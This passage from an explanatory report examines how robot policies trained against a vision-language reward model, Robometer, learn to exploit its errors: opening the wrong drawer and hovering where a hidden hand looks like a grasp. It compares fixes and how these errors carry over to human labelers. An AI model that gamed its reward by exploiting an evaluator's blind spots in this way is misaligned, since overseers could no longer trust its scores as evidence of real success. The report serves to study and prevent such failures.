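| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
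| Simulator's measure | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with re-rendered frames | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

On the robot, the wrong-drawer rate was 14.2 points higher after Robometer training than after training on the simulator's measure. The margin of error is about 10 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear. Rendering the final scene again without resetting the other objects didn't fix the problem. Giving no reward whenever another object moved also failed on the drawer task, because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

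Re-rendering requires a simulator that can reset each object. It also wouldn't have helped with the robot hand. The robot was supposed to grasp the ball, so the ball would stay where it was and the hand would still cover it. To expose that failure, the designer would have to render the scene from another angle.

In a different repair, Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 drawer attempts labeled with outcomes from the simulator, and multiplied its estimate of success by Robometer's score. With another starting policy, this reward raised success by 15.5 points but did not clearly change wrong-drawer failures. Including Robometer's score gave no measurable improvement over using the classifier alone.

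### What carries over to human labelers

The growth rule depends on the scores and how often each behavior occurs, so it also applies to a reward model fitted to human answers. Overall accuracy can mislead in the same way. Suppose labelers correctly judge 95 percent of comparisons between a real grasp and a visible miss, but only 50 percent of those between a real grasp and a hover. If a tenth of the comparisons involve hovers, the labelers are still right 90.5 percent of the time, so the designer should measure accuracy on hovers separately.

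The individual errors carry over less well. Several come from the way models interpret pictures and instructions, and probably wouldn't fool an attentive person.

| Model error | Would a person watching the same video make it? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a hidden or badly placed gripper as a grasp | Often plausible, as with the robot hand |
| Missing a slip between sampled frames | Less likely if the person sees the full video |
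| Scoring a clearly closed drawer as open | Unlikely |
| Accepting the upper drawer instead of the middle one | Unlikely if the person has read the instruction |
| Accepting an almost identical red cube | Possible, especially in a hurry |
| Reversing a score after a paraphrase | Unknown |

These answers rest mostly on judgment, because none of the four papers tested which failures people and models would each accept in the same footage. Jeung and colleagues asked people whether paraphrases had the same meaning, but did not ask them to score robots using those paraphrases. Newer general-purpose models may make fewer of the simple errors. GPT-6 Astra did well when Chen compared it with on-site operators, but none of the experiments here trained a policy against a model that recent.

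People and models could catch each other's mistakes where their errors differ. A person reviewing a model's highest-scoring videos would probably notice an open upper drawer, so even a short review should catch that kind of failure. But if the hand hides the ball, a person and a model watching from the same camera may both mistake the hover for a grasp, so adding a model doesn't replace an audit from another view.

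A designer can also apply the growth rule to human labelers before training begins. Suppose the starting policy makes 200 attempts, and a side camera shows 10 real grasps, 20 hovers and 170 misses. If labelers using the training camera give grasps an average value of 1, hovers 0.8 and misses 0, the overall average is 0.13. Hovers are above that average, so they will spread at first. Even if a better view lowers the value of a hover to 0.2, hovers will still be above the new average of 0.07. While real grasps are this rare, labelers have to value hovers almost as low as misses to keep hovering from spreading.
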